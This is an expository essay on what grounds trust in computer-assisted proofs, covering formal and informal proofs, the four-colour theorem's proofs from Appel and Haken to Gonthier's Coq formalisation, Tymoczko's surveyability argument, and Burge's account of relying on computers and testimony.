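# Trust in computer-assisted proofs, and how simplicity and legibility affect it

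## What a proof is, and what it means to trust one

A mathematical proof is an argument that derives a statement from assumptions its readers accept. In a computer-assisted proof, a computer found, carried out or checked at least part of that argument. The practice became widely known in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a very large computation to prove the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Since then, mathematicians have learned to write proofs as code that a program can check line by line, and AI companies have built language models that produce mathematical arguments in bulk. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026 runs to roughly 17 million lines of code, which Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes as too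 many for anyone to digest.

What justifies believing a computer-assisted proof depends on what "believe" and "proof" mean, and "proof" can refer to two rather different things.

### One theorem, proved twice

Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. A few trials (4 + 6 = 10, 12 + 2 = 14) illustrate it and leave infinitely many pairs untried. An informal proof, meaning an argument in ordinary mathematical language for readers who can fill in routine steps, deals with all of them together:

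> Let x and y be even integers. Then x = 2k and y = 2p for some integers k and p. So x + y = 2k + 2p = 2(k + p). Since k + p is an integer, x + y is twice an integer, which makes it even.

Even this short argument leaves the reader to fill in some of the reasoning. The course handout *Prove that the sum of two even integers is even* has a note on nearly every step. One note explains that k and p must be different letters, because using the same letter for both would cover only the case x = y. Another explains that k + p is an integer because the sum of two integers is always an integer. The handout justifies the middle step with the words "by algebra", which stand in for the distributive law.

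A formal proof uses a fixed logical language in which every step follows a stated rule, so that a machine can check it. Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people write and check formal proofs. The version below comes from Lean's own textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, with the letters changed to match the argument above:

```
def IsEven (x : Nat) := ∃ k, x = 2 * k

theorem even_plus_even (h1 : IsEven x) (h2 : IsEven y) :
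    IsEven (x + y) :=
  Exists.elim h1 (fun k (hk : x = 2 * k) =>
  Exists.elim h2 (fun p (hp : y = 2 * p) =>
    Exists.intro (k + p)
      (calc x + y
        _ = 2 * k + 2 * p := by rw [hk, hp]
        _ = 2 * (k + p)   := by rw [Nat.mul_add])))
```

The first line defines "even": x is even if there exists (∃) a k with x = 2k. The theorem assumes that x is even (h1) and that y is even (h2). Each `Exists.elim` takes one of these assumptions and names the number that exists and the equation it satisfies. `Exists.intro` does the reverse, proving that a suitable number exists from a particular number, here k + p, and a proof that it is suitable. That proof is the calculation at the end, where `rw` rewrites an expression using a known equation, and `Nat.mul_add` is the library's name for the distributive law. The formal proof cites this law explicitly, whereas the informal version left the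 algebra to the reader.

Strictly speaking, the informal proof and the Lean proof prove different theorems, though they look like the same argument in two notations. The informal proof was about integers, including negative ones, while `Nat` stands for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, so the Lean theorem does not cover −4 + −6. The mismatch is harmless here, but it is a lapse of fidelity, the agreement between a formal statement and the informal one it is supposed to represent.

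Nearly all published mathematics is informal. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, compares the proofs in research articles to blueprints, detailed enough to convince experts that a formal proof exists. *A New Style of Proof for Mathematics Organized as a Network* (2018) notes that someone outside a traditional proof's intended audience may be unable to check it, and someone inside that audience may still miss a mistake, whereas software can check a formal proof on its own. The logician Benzmüller (2019), in *What is a proof?*, wants mathematicians to supply both an informal proof for people and a formal one for machines whenever they can.

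Not everyone agrees that a formal proof makes an informal one more credible. *Why Do We Believe Theorems?* (2014) argues that informal proofs get their force from the meaning of their terms, which no formal calculus captures. It adds that a person has to read and transcribe the informal proof, and no machine can check that reading. On this account, a positive verdict from a computer would raise confidence in the theorem but not in the informal proof. The paper also claims that such verdicts are out of reach for many theorems. A later report counts against this claim. In October 2026 The Indian Express reported Anthropic's announcement that its model Claude had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 11 days. A defender could reply that this was a new proof guided by the old one, since it followed a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's argument. The reply has some merit, and it supports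 the narrower point that checking a theorem does not certify the paper it came from.

### What the computer does

A computer can work through a large number of cases, as Appel and Haken's did for the four-colour theorem. It can also search for a proof. In 1996 a theorem-proving program found one for the Robbins conjecture, a question about the axioms of Boolean algebra that had been open for about sixty years. A computer can check a formal proof, as was done for the Kepler conjecture on the densest packing of equal spheres. Thomas Hales estimated that this formalisation took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. A language model can write an informal proof. On 6 October 2026, according to The Indian Express, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by one of its models. Three were taken down the next day because a sign error in one invalidated a construction that the other two relied on.

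The reasons to doubt a computer-assisted proof depend on what the computer did. If it checked cases, both the program and the separate argument that the cases cover every possibility must be correct. If it searched for a proof, the search method can be unreliable as long as the resulting proof can be checked independently. If a language model wrote an informal proof, a person or another program needs to check it, because fluent prose may contain invalid steps. In OpenAI's collection, only 300 of the 719 remaining main results (about 42%) had a Lean formalisation that a program could check.

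A model can also write its argument in Lean, whose checker can verify the steps. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) argues that one then has to trust the checker and can ignore the model's reasoning. People still have to judge what the formal statement means.

### Four attitudes under one word

Someone who "trusts" a mathematical result may believe the statement, believe that a given proof of it is correct, accept the result as established so that others can build on it, or understand why it holds. In textbook cases, such as the even-number theorem, all four occur together, which is probably why people use one word for them. Research mathematics has many other such cases.

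Mathematicians often believe a statement long before anyone proves it. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about where a certain function equals zero, which bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. In 2023, Gowers described mathematicians as quietly confident that it is true, though Andrew Odlyzko, who had done some of the heaviest computation on the problem, was agnostic. The confidence rested on several kinds of evidence. A search for counterexamples up to a height of about 3 × 10¹² had found none, related statements about similar functions had been proved, and several of the hypothesis's consequences had been proved without assuming it.

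Mathematicians who believed the Riemann hypothesis still did not treat it as proved. In *Problems of the Millennium*, the number theorist Peter Sarnak (2004) called an extended form of it a "very reliable working hypothesis" but still listed separately the results that depended on it. One of these results concerns which whole numbers can be written as x² + y² + 10z², a question Ramanujan studied. Simple remainder tests rule out some numbers, and Ramanujan listed 16 others that pass the tests but still cannot be written this way. If the extended hypothesis holds, there are exactly 18 such exceptions. Without it, number theorists could show only that the number of exceptions is finite. Few of them expected a nineteenth, but they still stated the theorem as conditional on the hypothesis.

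One can also believe a statement and doubt a proof of it. Michael Atiyah, among the most honoured mathematicians of his time, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2018. Popular Science's *A British mathematician thinks he’s cracked a secret worth a million bucks* reported that many colleagues were wary of his argument. Their wariness was no reason to think the hypothesis false. With formal proofs, the reverse is also possible in a sense, even though a correct proof guarantees its conclusion. A person can be certain of the Lean proof above and, on that evidence, have no view about −4 + −6.

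Mathematicians can accept a proof before they fully believe it. The referees of the *Annals of Mathematics* spent years on Hales's original proof of the Kepler conjecture and could not certify all of it, but the journal published it in 2005. Acceptance doesn't guarantee correctness either, and *Accepted proofs* (Granville, 2023) discusses accepted proofs that the community later found to be fundamentally wrong. It is harder to find theorems that mathematicians accept without believing them at all, and the closest example is how they treat axioms. Neither the continuum hypothesis (a claim about the sizes of infinite sets) nor its negation follows from the standard axioms, so a mathematician can build on either one without believing it is true.

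A proof and an understanding of why the statement is true can exist without each other. No human yet understands the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though the mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, calls it "exceedingly likely to be correct". Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 4 is the sum of two odd primes, has no proof, but there is a good idea of why it holds. Computers have confirmed it up to 4 × 10¹⁸, which alone proves little, since almost all numbers are larger than that. Gowers gives more weight to a model that treats the primes as if they were random, subject to a few constraints. If n is a multiple of 3 and p is a prime other than 3, then n − p cannot be a multiple of 3, which makes it more likely to be prime. Even multiples of 3 should therefore split into two primes in about twice as many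 ways as other even numbers. The full formula predicts the number of ways for each n, and the tables match it closely. This looks very much like a reason why the conjecture is true, but it is nowhere near a proof.

In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the topologist William Thurston (1993) thought that most of the unease about computer proofs was about understanding. He thought the controversy over Appel and Haken's work had little to do with doubt about the theorem or the proof, and compared it to the experience of people new to computers who print out the first 10,000 primes and then find that they did not want a printout. This is one participant's reading of his colleagues, and others did raise doubts about correctness. But it shows how two people can argue about "trust" in the same proof and mean different things by it.

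### Three properties called simplicity

Mathematicians who praise a proof as "simple" may mean that it is short, that it is easy to read, or that it shows why the result holds.

Lean's textbook proves the identity (x + y)(x + y) = xx + yx + xy + yy in several ways. One proof is a chain of four equations, each with the rule that justifies it. Another is a single command, `simp`, which applies known identities repeatedly, in any order, until nothing remains to prove. The textbook recommends the command for brevity but calls the chain "more natural and perspicuous". The one-line proof is shorter because it omits the steps a reader could check. A proof's length also depends on how much Lean displays. With the normally hidden details shown, the single character 0 expands into a nested expression that specifies a type, a numeral and a rule for interpreting numerals.

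A proof is legible if its intended reader can follow and check it with reasonable effort. That effort varies enormously with the reader and the format. According to Thurston, specialists in the same subfield can often explain the solution to a major problem to each other in minutes of conversation. The same proof takes an hour as a talk and 15 or 20 pages as a paper, which those specialists need hours or days to read. Even the basic concepts may be unfamiliar to readers outside the subfield.

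Explanatory power is different again, as one of Gowers's examples shows. The number e^(π√163) equals 262537412640768743.99999999999925…, which is extremely close to a whole number. Anyone who can follow the arithmetic can confirm this by calculation, but the closeness still looks like a fluke. The explanation is that the number has a natural expansion as a series whose first two terms are the whole numbers 640320³ and 744, and whose later terms are all tiny. Seeing why such a series exists takes advanced number theory, so for most people the argument that explains the fact is much harder to read than the calculation that confirms it.

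Matthew Inglis and Andrew Aberdein, whose work *As Thurston Says* summarises, analysed the adjectives that mathematicians apply to proofs and found four clusters: aesthetics, intricacy, precision and utility. These clusters of words do not correspond neatly to shortness, legibility and explanation, but they are further evidence against treating the goodness of a proof as a single quality that varies only in degree.

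People accept short, clear and illuminating proofs more readily than long, opaque ones. Whether this preference is a good guide to correctness depends on which property of a proof affects which attitude towards it. Shortness may be a reason to believe a proof is correct when people check it, but not once a machine has checked every line. Legibility might help readers find errors, or it might only make them comfortable. It is also unclear whether an explanation counts as evidence for a statement or is worth having for its own sake, and whether a community should insist on one before it builds on the result.

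## Whether a proof must be readable by a person

With Appel and Haken's proof, the four-colour theorem became the first famous theorem whose proof no person could check without a machine. Philosophers have used the proof ever since to ask whether people must be able to read a proof. Most of it is ordinary mathematics, and its strategy goes back to a mistaken proof from 1879.

### How the four-colour proof works

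Mathematicians first turn the map into a network. Each country becomes a point, and a line joins two points when their countries share a border. A point's degree is the number of lines that meet there, which is the number of neighbours the country has. Adding lines never makes colouring easier, so they need only consider triangulations, which are networks whose regions are all triangles.

Suppose the theorem is false. Then some triangulations need five colours, and one of these has the fewest points. This is the minimal counterexample, and four colours are enough for anything smaller. The proof rules it out in two steps:

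- Every triangulation contains at least one arrangement of points, or configuration, from a certain finite list. Such a list is called unavoidable.
- No configuration on the list can occur in a minimal counterexample. Such a configuration is called reducible.

Alfred Kempe, a London barrister, tried this in 1879 with a list of four configurations: a point with two, three, four or five neighbours. The list is unavoidable because of Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2, which relates the numbers of points, lines and regions. In a triangulation each region has three lines and each line borders two regions, so 3F = 2E. Substituting this into Euler's formula gives E = 3V − 6. The degrees of all the points add up to 2E, so adding up 6 minus the degree for every point gives 6V − 2E = 12. Since this total is positive, some point has fewer than six neighbours.

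Kempe then had to show that each configuration is reducible. If a point has three neighbours, we can remove it, colour the rest with four colours, and put it back in a colour its neighbours lack. The same method works for a point with four neighbours unless they all have different colours, say red, green, blue and yellow in order around it. In that case, we take the chain of all points that can be reached from the red neighbour through red and blue points alone. If this chain does not include the blue neighbour, swapping red and blue along it frees red for the removed point. If it does, it separates the green neighbour from the yellow one. A green-and-yellow chain starting at the green neighbour therefore cannot reach the yellow one, and swapping its colours frees green.

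Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem was short, clever and entirely readable. Mathematicians accepted it for over a decade, according to Quanta Magazine (2023), but in 1890 Percy Heawood pointed out an error. When a region has five neighbours, Kempe makes two colour swaps in a row, and the first swap can break the chain that the second depends on.

Appel and Haken kept Kempe's plan but replaced the five-neighbour point with larger configurations. They found an unavoidable list by discharging, a method due to Heinrich Heesch. Discharging assigns each point a charge of 6 minus its degree, then moves charge between neighbouring points. The total stays at 12, so some point must still have a positive charge afterwards, and a list of all the surroundings in which that can happen is therefore unavoidable.

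Appel and Haken give a small example in their account of the work. Kempe's argument already deals with degrees below five, so every point has degree five or more. Each point of degree five starts with charge 1 and gives 1/5 to every neighbour of degree seven or more, so it ends up positive only if it has a neighbour of degree five or six. A point of degree six starts with charge 0 and receives none. A point of degree seven starts at −1, so it ends up positive only if at least six of its seven neighbours have degree five, and two of those must be next to each other. A point of degree eight starts at −2 and receives at most 8/5, and points of higher degree end up even more negative. So every such triangulation has a point of degree five next to a point of degree five or six.

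A reader can check the short discharging argument in a few minutes, but neither of the two configurations it produces is reducible. To get a list of only reducible configurations, Appel and Haken needed 487 discharging rules and 1,482 configurations.

The computer tested each configuration for reducibility. Each configuration has a ring of points around it. For every way of colouring the ring, the program determined whether the colouring extends inwards, and if not, whether Kempe's swaps could turn it into one that does. Some configurations needed a stronger version of the test. A ring of 11 points has 7,381 essentially different colourings, and a ring of 14 has almost 200,000. The whole proof took about 1,200 hours of computer time.

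### What people could read, and what they did read

A mathematician could follow the strategy and the discharging argument in Appel and Haken's proof of the four-color theorem. Appel and Haken thought that checking the discharging by hand would take a couple of months. But Wilson, in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, reports their estimate that checking the reduction of just one of the harder configurations would take a person about five years of 40-hour weeks. During refereeing, Jean Mayer worked through the discharging with Appel step by step, while an independent computer program checked the reductions.

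Few people read even the part of Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem that a person could check. Appel's daughter Laurel went through the 700 pages of detailed working and found about 800 mistakes, most of them typing errors. She corrected all but 50 herself, and the rest took five days to repair. This reassured Haken, because it suggested that a bad configuration could always be replaced with a good one without invalidating the proof. Thomas's *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* quotes Appel and Haken's description of the published version, which included 50 pages of text and diagrams, almost 2,500 further diagrams and 400 pages of microfiche. They admitted that few mathematicians had read it in detail. The most thorough outside check that Thomas knew of was by Ulrich Schmidt, who checked about 40% of the discharging part in the year he had for his master's thesis. Schmidt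 found a mistake that took Haken two weeks to correct, and rumours of a fatal error followed.

Mathematicians disagreed about whether the computer calculation or the hand-checked part of the four-color proof was more worrying. Appel recalled that after a talk at Berkeley in 1977, listeners over forty could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, while those under forty could not believe that a proof with 700 pages of hand calculation was correct. This is an anecdote, but the younger group had a point, since by the 1990s the hand-checked part troubled specialists most.

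### Tymoczko's argument

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting Appel and Haken's work meant changing what the word "proof" means. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, reconstruct his reasoning roughly as follows:

1. Proofs in the traditional sense are convincing, surveyable and formalisable. They persuade mathematicians, people can check them, and someone could in principle write them out in a formal language.
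2. The proof of the four-colour theorem is convincing and formalisable, but it is not surveyable, because nobody could check its computations in a lifetime.
3. Confidence in a computer rests on experience of how machines and programs behave. A proof that depends on a computer's output therefore contains an experiment.
4. So either the four-colour theorem has no proof, or the concept of proof has changed and mathematics has become partly empirical.

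Tymoczko chose the second option. He called the theorem the first mathematical statement known a posteriori, meaning through experience and not by reasoning alone. He thought mathematicians now had to accept the kind of error that experimental scientists have always had to accept.

He also imagined a supercomputer reporting a proof that ordinary arithmetic is inconsistent, with the proof too long and complex for anyone to understand in detail. Most mathematicians would probably suspect the machine, but they would also suspect a human colleague who announced the same result, because the claim is so unlikely. Readers could settle the matter by working through the colleague's proof themselves, but they would have to use other programs to check the computer's.

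Two of Tymoczko's assumptions about the 1976 proof were generous. He granted that it was convincing, but when Haken presented it in Toronto that August, many in the audience expressed unease and some seemed to hope for an error in the printouts. William Tutte, a leading graph theorist who had recently doubted that the method could work, endorsed it. Tymoczko also granted that the proof was formalisable, which was still a prediction in 1979. Georges Gonthier confirmed it in 2005, though for a later version of the proof.

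His critics concentrated on surveyability and on the step from computers to experiments.

### Following each step and grasping the whole

Secco and Pereira complain that Tymoczko uses "survey" loosely, to mean sometimes taking in a proof at a glance, sometimes checking it step by step, and sometimes carrying out the calculations by hand. They recommend Bassler's distinction between local surveyability, the ability to verify each step, and global surveyability, the ability to see why the steps together prove the theorem.

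The four-colour proof does well on the global test, because a reader can understand why an unavoidable list of reducible configurations rules out a minimal counterexample, and therefore why the computer's results would be enough. It fails the local test because nobody can follow the reductions one by one. Ochigame (2023), in *Automated Mathematics and the Reconfiguration of Proof and Labor*, traces a similar contrast to two older ideals, taken from the philosopher Ian Hacking. The ideal associated with Descartes is to hold a whole proof in the mind at once, while the one associated with Leibniz is to lay out every step so that someone can check it mechanically. Mathematics has rarely met either ideal in full. For proofs like Appel and Haken's, Ochigame describes a compromise in which a person should understand the general strategy and the program that checked the cases.

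Appel defended a similar view in 1984. He argued that most mathematicians with some knowledge of computing would be satisfied with a copy of the program, a way to verify the inputs and evidence that the program ran to the end. A doubtful reader could write another program. Appel called such a proof "easily replicable". On this view, people survey the method of calculation but need not read the calculation itself.

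The philosopher Paul Teller thought that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. If a computer uses the same methods of inference as people and its output contains no mistakes, that output is a proof in the old sense. A student who cannot follow a professor's argument has no reason to think the professor has invented a new kind of proof. Doubts about a long computation are doubts about whether a correct proof exists, not about what the word "proof" means.

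This seems right about the definition of proof, and it avoids the conclusion that the concept had to change. It does less to explain how anyone knows the theorem, which was Tymoczko's main concern. Even if the printouts contain a traditional proof, mathematicians believe so because a machine produced them. The logician Dag Prawitz therefore agreed with Tymoczko that they know the theorem only a posteriori, but he denied that this makes it less certain, since a computer's report can deserve more trust than a person's. Prawitz thus separated two claims that Tymoczko had treated as parts of a single change.

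Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker objected that the situation was not new. People who do long calculations on paper also rely on experience, such as evidence that they copy figures accurately and rarely lose their place. If relying on such evidence makes a result empirical, then parts of mathematics were empirical long before 1976. Appel and Haken's handwritten pages contained 800 mistakes, and the two came to trust them because of evidence about the checking process, namely that three people read the pages and the corrections held up. A defender of Tymoczko could reply that a person doing arithmetic also understands each step, while a person reading a printout need not. That difference is real, but it concerns understanding, and Tymoczko's third premise was about empirical evidence.

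The word "experiment" is also misleading because, although running the program may resemble an experiment, the inference from its results to the four-colour theorem is deductive. Edward Swart, who was working on the four-colour problem himself when Appel and Haken finished, described their proof as an ordinary proof by exhaustion. Such a proof reduces a theorem to a set of cases, lists them all and confirms that each has the required property. Swart saw no number of cases beyond which the argument stops being a proof, even if only a computer can check them all. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, contrasts such proofs with the numerical evidence for the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody accepts as a proof. Unlike that evidence, the four-colour proof includes a separate argument that the list of cases covers every possibility.

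After these replies, not much remains of the claim that the theorem changed the meaning of "proof". What survives is the more modest point that mathematicians' reasons for believing a theorem can include evidence that a machine works. (The philosopher Tyler Burge later disputed even that such knowledge has to be empirical.)

### A human proof that no one has read in full

The classification of finite simple groups is a difficult case for the view that one person should be able to survey a proof. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, somewhat as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. The theorem gives a complete list of them, consisting of 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups.

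The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills more than 10,000 pages in several hundred articles by about a hundred authors, most of whom worked between the 1950s and the 1980s. Computers played a small part, mainly in constructing some of the sporadic groups. Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the effort, announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete, but one large case, the quasithin groups, turned out to depend on an unfinished manuscript. Other mathematicians had already been using the classification for years when Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published a proof of that case in 2004, in two volumes totaling more than 1,200 pages.

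No one is known to have checked the entire proof personally. It matches Ochigame's account of highly specialised proofs well, since each part has a group of trusted specialists who understand it. A handful of experts also know how the parts fit together. The proof is therefore surveyable in a sense, but by a community rather than by one person.

Tymoczko could answer that a person could survey the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, even if no one has, but that no one could survey the four-colour reductions. This distinction has some merit. At five pages a day, a very determined specialist could read 10,000 pages in 2,000 working days. If only a tenth of Appel and Haken's 1,482 configurations took five years each, a single reader would need about 740 years.

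The gap shrinks when people share the work, as they did for the classification. A hundred readers could do 740 years of checking in under eight years. The project would be foolish because tired people would make more mistakes than the program, but that is also a reason to doubt that human reading made the older proofs reliable. A stronger version of Tymoczko's reply is that somebody understood each page of the classification when writing it. For the four-colour theorem, people understood the general argument and the program, but nobody followed the run. This is a loss if the aim is to learn why each configuration is reducible, but it is hard to see why it should count against the theorem's truth when other programs give the same answer.

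### Fewer cases or mechanical checking

In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to verify Appel and Haken's proof and gave up after about a week. They spent a year finding their own proof along the same general lines and published it in 1997. It has 633 configurations and only 32 discharging rules.

This version, often described as simpler, does have a simpler theoretical part, but it is no easier to check without a computer. Of the 633 configurations, 137 have a ring of 14 points, and Gonthier, in *Formal Proof*, puts the number of cases for a ring of that size at about 20 million. Robertson and his colleagues also used a program for most of the discharging, which Appel and Haken had done by hand. The program's input was a script of about 13,000 lines. A person could read any line of it, but Thomas said that he and his coauthors lacked the persistence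 to verify them all.

Thomas saw two problems with the 1976 proof. Part of it needed a computer, and nobody had independently verified all of the part that supposedly did not. The 1997 proof still needed a computer but made progress on the second problem. Two of his students rechecked the computer work, one of them using a separate program in a different language for the unavoidability part. A student in Slovenia wrote further programs and confirmed both parts. Thomas conceded that the compilers and hardware had to be taken on faith, but he thought a person was far more likely to slip during that much case-checking than every machine was to make the same error.

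Gonthier was less impressed by repeated runs. Rerunning code does not reveal mistakes in how it was written. Separately written programs are better evidence, although two programmers can misread the same definition in the same way. In 2000 he set out to formally prove part of the 1997 code correct. He succeeded, but then had to ask whether his specification of the code was correct. He therefore formalised the entire theorem in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, finishing in 2005. Coq checked both the programs and the argument connecting them to the theorem. Readers still have to trust Coq's small kernel and the statement of the theorem.

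Most surprisingly, the readable half of the proof took longer to formalise. The graph theory took a few years, whereas the reducibility check, which had caused all the controversy, took a few months of part-time work. Published accounts had relied on pictures and on facts that experts regarded as common knowledge, neither of which a formal proof can use. Human readers had therefore been filling in much more than they realised. Gonthier's version also reduces how much a sceptic has to read. Confirming that the final theorem is stated correctly requires reading about 40 lines of elementary topology and about 100 lines of axioms for the real numbers, but none of the 5,000 lines of combinatorics behind the main argument.

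| Proof | Configurations | How the list was shown to be unavoidable | How reducibility was checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appel and Haken, 1977 | 1,482 | By hand | Program |
| Robertson and colleagues, 1997 | 633 | Mostly by program | Program |
| Gonthier, 2005 | The same 633 | Formal proof in Coq | Formal proof in Coq |
| Inoue and colleagues, 2026 | More than 8,200 | Mostly by program | Program |

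The latest proof of the four colour theorem is a good test of whether the number of cases matters. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations and Near-Linear Time* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of places where a triangulation can be reduced grows in proportion to its size. Some of these places are short cycles of lines rather than configurations. Earlier proofs guaranteed only one such place. Because an algorithm can work on many places in each round, it can colour a map with n countries in time proportional to n log n, where the 1997 method needed n². A later preprint reaches linear time, according to Geekweek's *Algorytm rozwiązał słynną zagadkę po 174 latach. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*.

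The proof by Inoue and colleagues uses a list of more than 8,200 configurations and a search over more than 2¹⁰⁰ possible neighbourhoods, which the program can handle only by grouping them together. They say that no human needs to look at the configurations. They want people to read and verify everything except the execution of the programs, and they use a computer where the code is easier to understand than a case analysis by hand. They have no formal proof, because the computation needs a fast language, C++, and a proof assistant would first need an accepted formal account of that language and its libraries. They asked Google's Gemini model to check the work, but say that this guarantees nothing.

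FOCS, a major computer science conference, accepted a preliminary version, and there has been no obvious outcry over the number of cases. This suggests that a long list of cases is no longer a serious obstacle to acceptance. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the four-colour theorem was no longer in doubt and few people have had time to check the new paper's details.

It is harder to say what changed mathematicians' minds about the original theorem, since nobody seems to have surveyed them at the time. If acceptance means being willing to build on a result, it came early. In 1993 Robertson, Seymour and Thomas used the four-colour theorem to settle a case of Hadwiger's conjecture, which generalises it, before they had published their own proof of the theorem and despite their doubts about Appel and Haken's. Gonthier suggests that the controversy may have died down with Appel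 and Haken's corrected book of 1989 and the revised proof of the 1990s, well before his own work. Wilson, however, writes that the formal proof finally allowed the doubters to consider the problem solved.

Mechanical checking probably did more to build trust in the proof than the smaller number of cases, if that includes checking by ordinary programs that other people can rewrite and run. Even after the number of configurations fell from 1,482 to 633, the reductions were still too long for a person to check. But replacing the unchecked handwork with something outsiders could test removed a specific reason for doubt. Formal verification then gave mathematicians a much better reason for a belief most of them already held. Familiarity with computers must also have helped, as must the retirement of some of the people who were over forty in 1977.

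### The search for a proof without a computer

As of October 2026, nobody has found a proof of the four-colour theorem that people can check without a computer. Inoue and colleagues state that all correct proofs use computers for finite checks that people could not do reliably. Their co-author Thorup guesses that a "four-color disease" has infected at least 1,000 mathematicians, according to Popular Science's *Mathematicians make a breakthrough in 174-year-old problem*. In Geekweek's report, he says the main symptom is the belief that such a simple statement must have a simple proof.

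The existing method is unlikely to produce a proof of the four color theorem that a person can read. Edward Moore constructed a map in which the smallest reducible configuration has a ring of 12 points, so every unavoidable list of reducible configurations must include one with a ring at least that large. A different approach might avoid the problem. *A new way to prove configuration reducibility using gauge theory* (2024) applies ideas from mathematical physics to reducibility, though a proof on the usual plan would still need an unavoidable list. The theorem also has equivalent versions in other areas, including one about products of vectors in three-dimensional space, but these have not yet led to a new proof.

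Some of the strongest complaints about Appel and Haken's work concerned its lack of a conceptual proof. The mathematician Ian Stewart said the answer looked like "a kind of monstrous coincidence", because the proof did not explain why an unavoidable list of reducible configurations should exist. One head of department refused to let Appel and Haken meet his graduate students. He feared that no first-rate mathematician would look for a decent proof now that the credit for being first was gone.

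The 2026 result makes the coincidence look a little less monstrous. If a map contains places to reduce it almost everywhere, finding one takes little luck. But the explanation for why these places are so common still depends on thousands of configurations that only a computer has examined. Appel and Haken thought that an elegant proof might be found one day, but also that none might exist. Half a century without one is some evidence that none exists, though it falls well short of showing that the proof cannot be shortened.

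## Relying on a machine and relying on a colleague

Few mathematicians who use the four-colour theorem have read a proof of it, and the same is true of most other theorems they use. A number theorist who needs a result from geometry looks it up, checks that it applies, and cites it. She believes it because an author wrote a proof, a referee approved it and nobody has objected since.

Granville (2023) writes in *Proof in the time of machines* that specialists share the checking of difficult results, as they did for the classification of finite simple groups. They skip steps that look standard, assuming that a slip there would be easy to repair. They usually read to learn something they can use rather than to certify every line.

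Unlike a program, a colleague can answer questions and has a reputation to lose, but a colleague also gets tired. The philosopher Tyler Burge gave the most developed argument that, despite these differences, belief in a computer's result rests on the same kind of basis as belief in a colleague's.

### Burge on taking a source's word

In 1993 Burge proposed that people are entitled to accept what a source presents as true if they understand it and have no stronger reason to doubt it. He called this the Acceptance Principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* sets out his argument in three steps: speech and writing are signs of thought, thought is a sign of a rational source, and one can rely on rational sources to present truths.

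Listeners do not have to go through this argument themselves. Begby explains in *Cognition through Understanding* that Burge separates justification, which involves having reasons, from entitlement, which comes from using a capacity that works properly. A child who sees a dog is entitled to believe that a dog is there, although the child could not defend the reliability of eyesight.

Burge also claimed that knowledge gained from someone else can be a priori, meaning that its support does not come from the senses. The listener has to hear the words, but hearing them only makes the knowledge possible and is not part of its justification. Burge compared this to memory in a long proof. A mathematician at step 40 may rely on her memory of proving a lemma at step 5, but she does not add "my memory is reliable" as a premise. Her memory keeps the lemma available, and its support is still the earlier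 proof. Similarly, a student may need to see a diagram to grasp a geometrical proof, even though the proof does not depend on any fact about the ink.

Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, illustrates Burge's view with examples of one person telling another something. If Sally knows a priori that 65,537 is prime and tells Rick, who has no other evidence, then on Burge's view Rick knows it a priori too. But if Steve tells Rachel that housecats are smaller than koalas, her knowledge is empirical because his is.

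In 1998 Burge extended the argument to computers. The obvious objection is Tymoczko's claim that anyone who trusts a program relies on an empirical premise that the hardware and software are reliable.

In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, Duede and Davey (2024) explain Burge's reply that Appel and Haken did not need this premise. On his view, they inferred the theorem from the computer's reasoning, just as the mathematician infers her result from the lemma and not from a fact about her brain. They did have to test the program, but the tests only established that the computer was carrying out that reasoning. Evidence of a malfunction would have removed their entitlement, but without such evidence they did not first have to prove that the computer was working. Wong defends a similar position, in which experience plays only an enabling role in knowledge gained from computers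 or from other people.

The comparison between relying on a program and relying on memory is weak. Nobody can reason at length without memory, so nobody could prove it reliable before relying on it. But people can reason without any particular program, and they can test it against other programs. If Appel and Haken had skipped the tests, we would think their confidence was misplaced even if the program happened to be correct. Burge can still classify the tests as a precondition rather than part of the support, but it is hard to see what difference that makes.

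Burge later gave up the claim that knowledge from testimony can be purely a priori. Malmgren (2013), in *A Priori Testimony Revisited*, had objected that people who learn something from a source also believe that the source said it. She argued that this belief is part of their reason for accepting what they heard, and that its support is always empirical. Burge changed his mind for a different reason. He had noticed that people can be entitled to a belief even when they misheard or imagined the words, and concluded that the entitlement did not depend on perception. He later decided that people are entitled to the belief in such cases only because they presume that their perception is generally reliable. According to Begby, he now accepts that testimony always provides some empirical support, though he thinks the empirical part is often minor.

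The retraction was about testimony, but the reason for it seems to apply to print-outs as well, since somebody has to read them. It also applies to a journal article whose main theorem the reader takes on trust. So it gives no reason to rank a colleague above a computer. The difference between following a proof and accepting a result from someone or something else is more important, and most mathematicians do the second far more often.

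### When nobody can follow the machine's reasoning

Duede and Davey accept Burge's 1998 account of the four-colour theorem, but they think it depends on the program being mathematically transparent, which neural networks are not. They call a program mathematically transparent if its users understand the procedure it follows and how the code carries it out. Appel and Haken could in principle have said at any moment which configuration the computer was examining and what it was doing with it, and the program was carrying out their own reasoning, only faster.

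Engineers know how training adjusts a neural network's numerical weights, and they can print out every weight, but they generally cannot say what procedure the trained network follows to answer a question.

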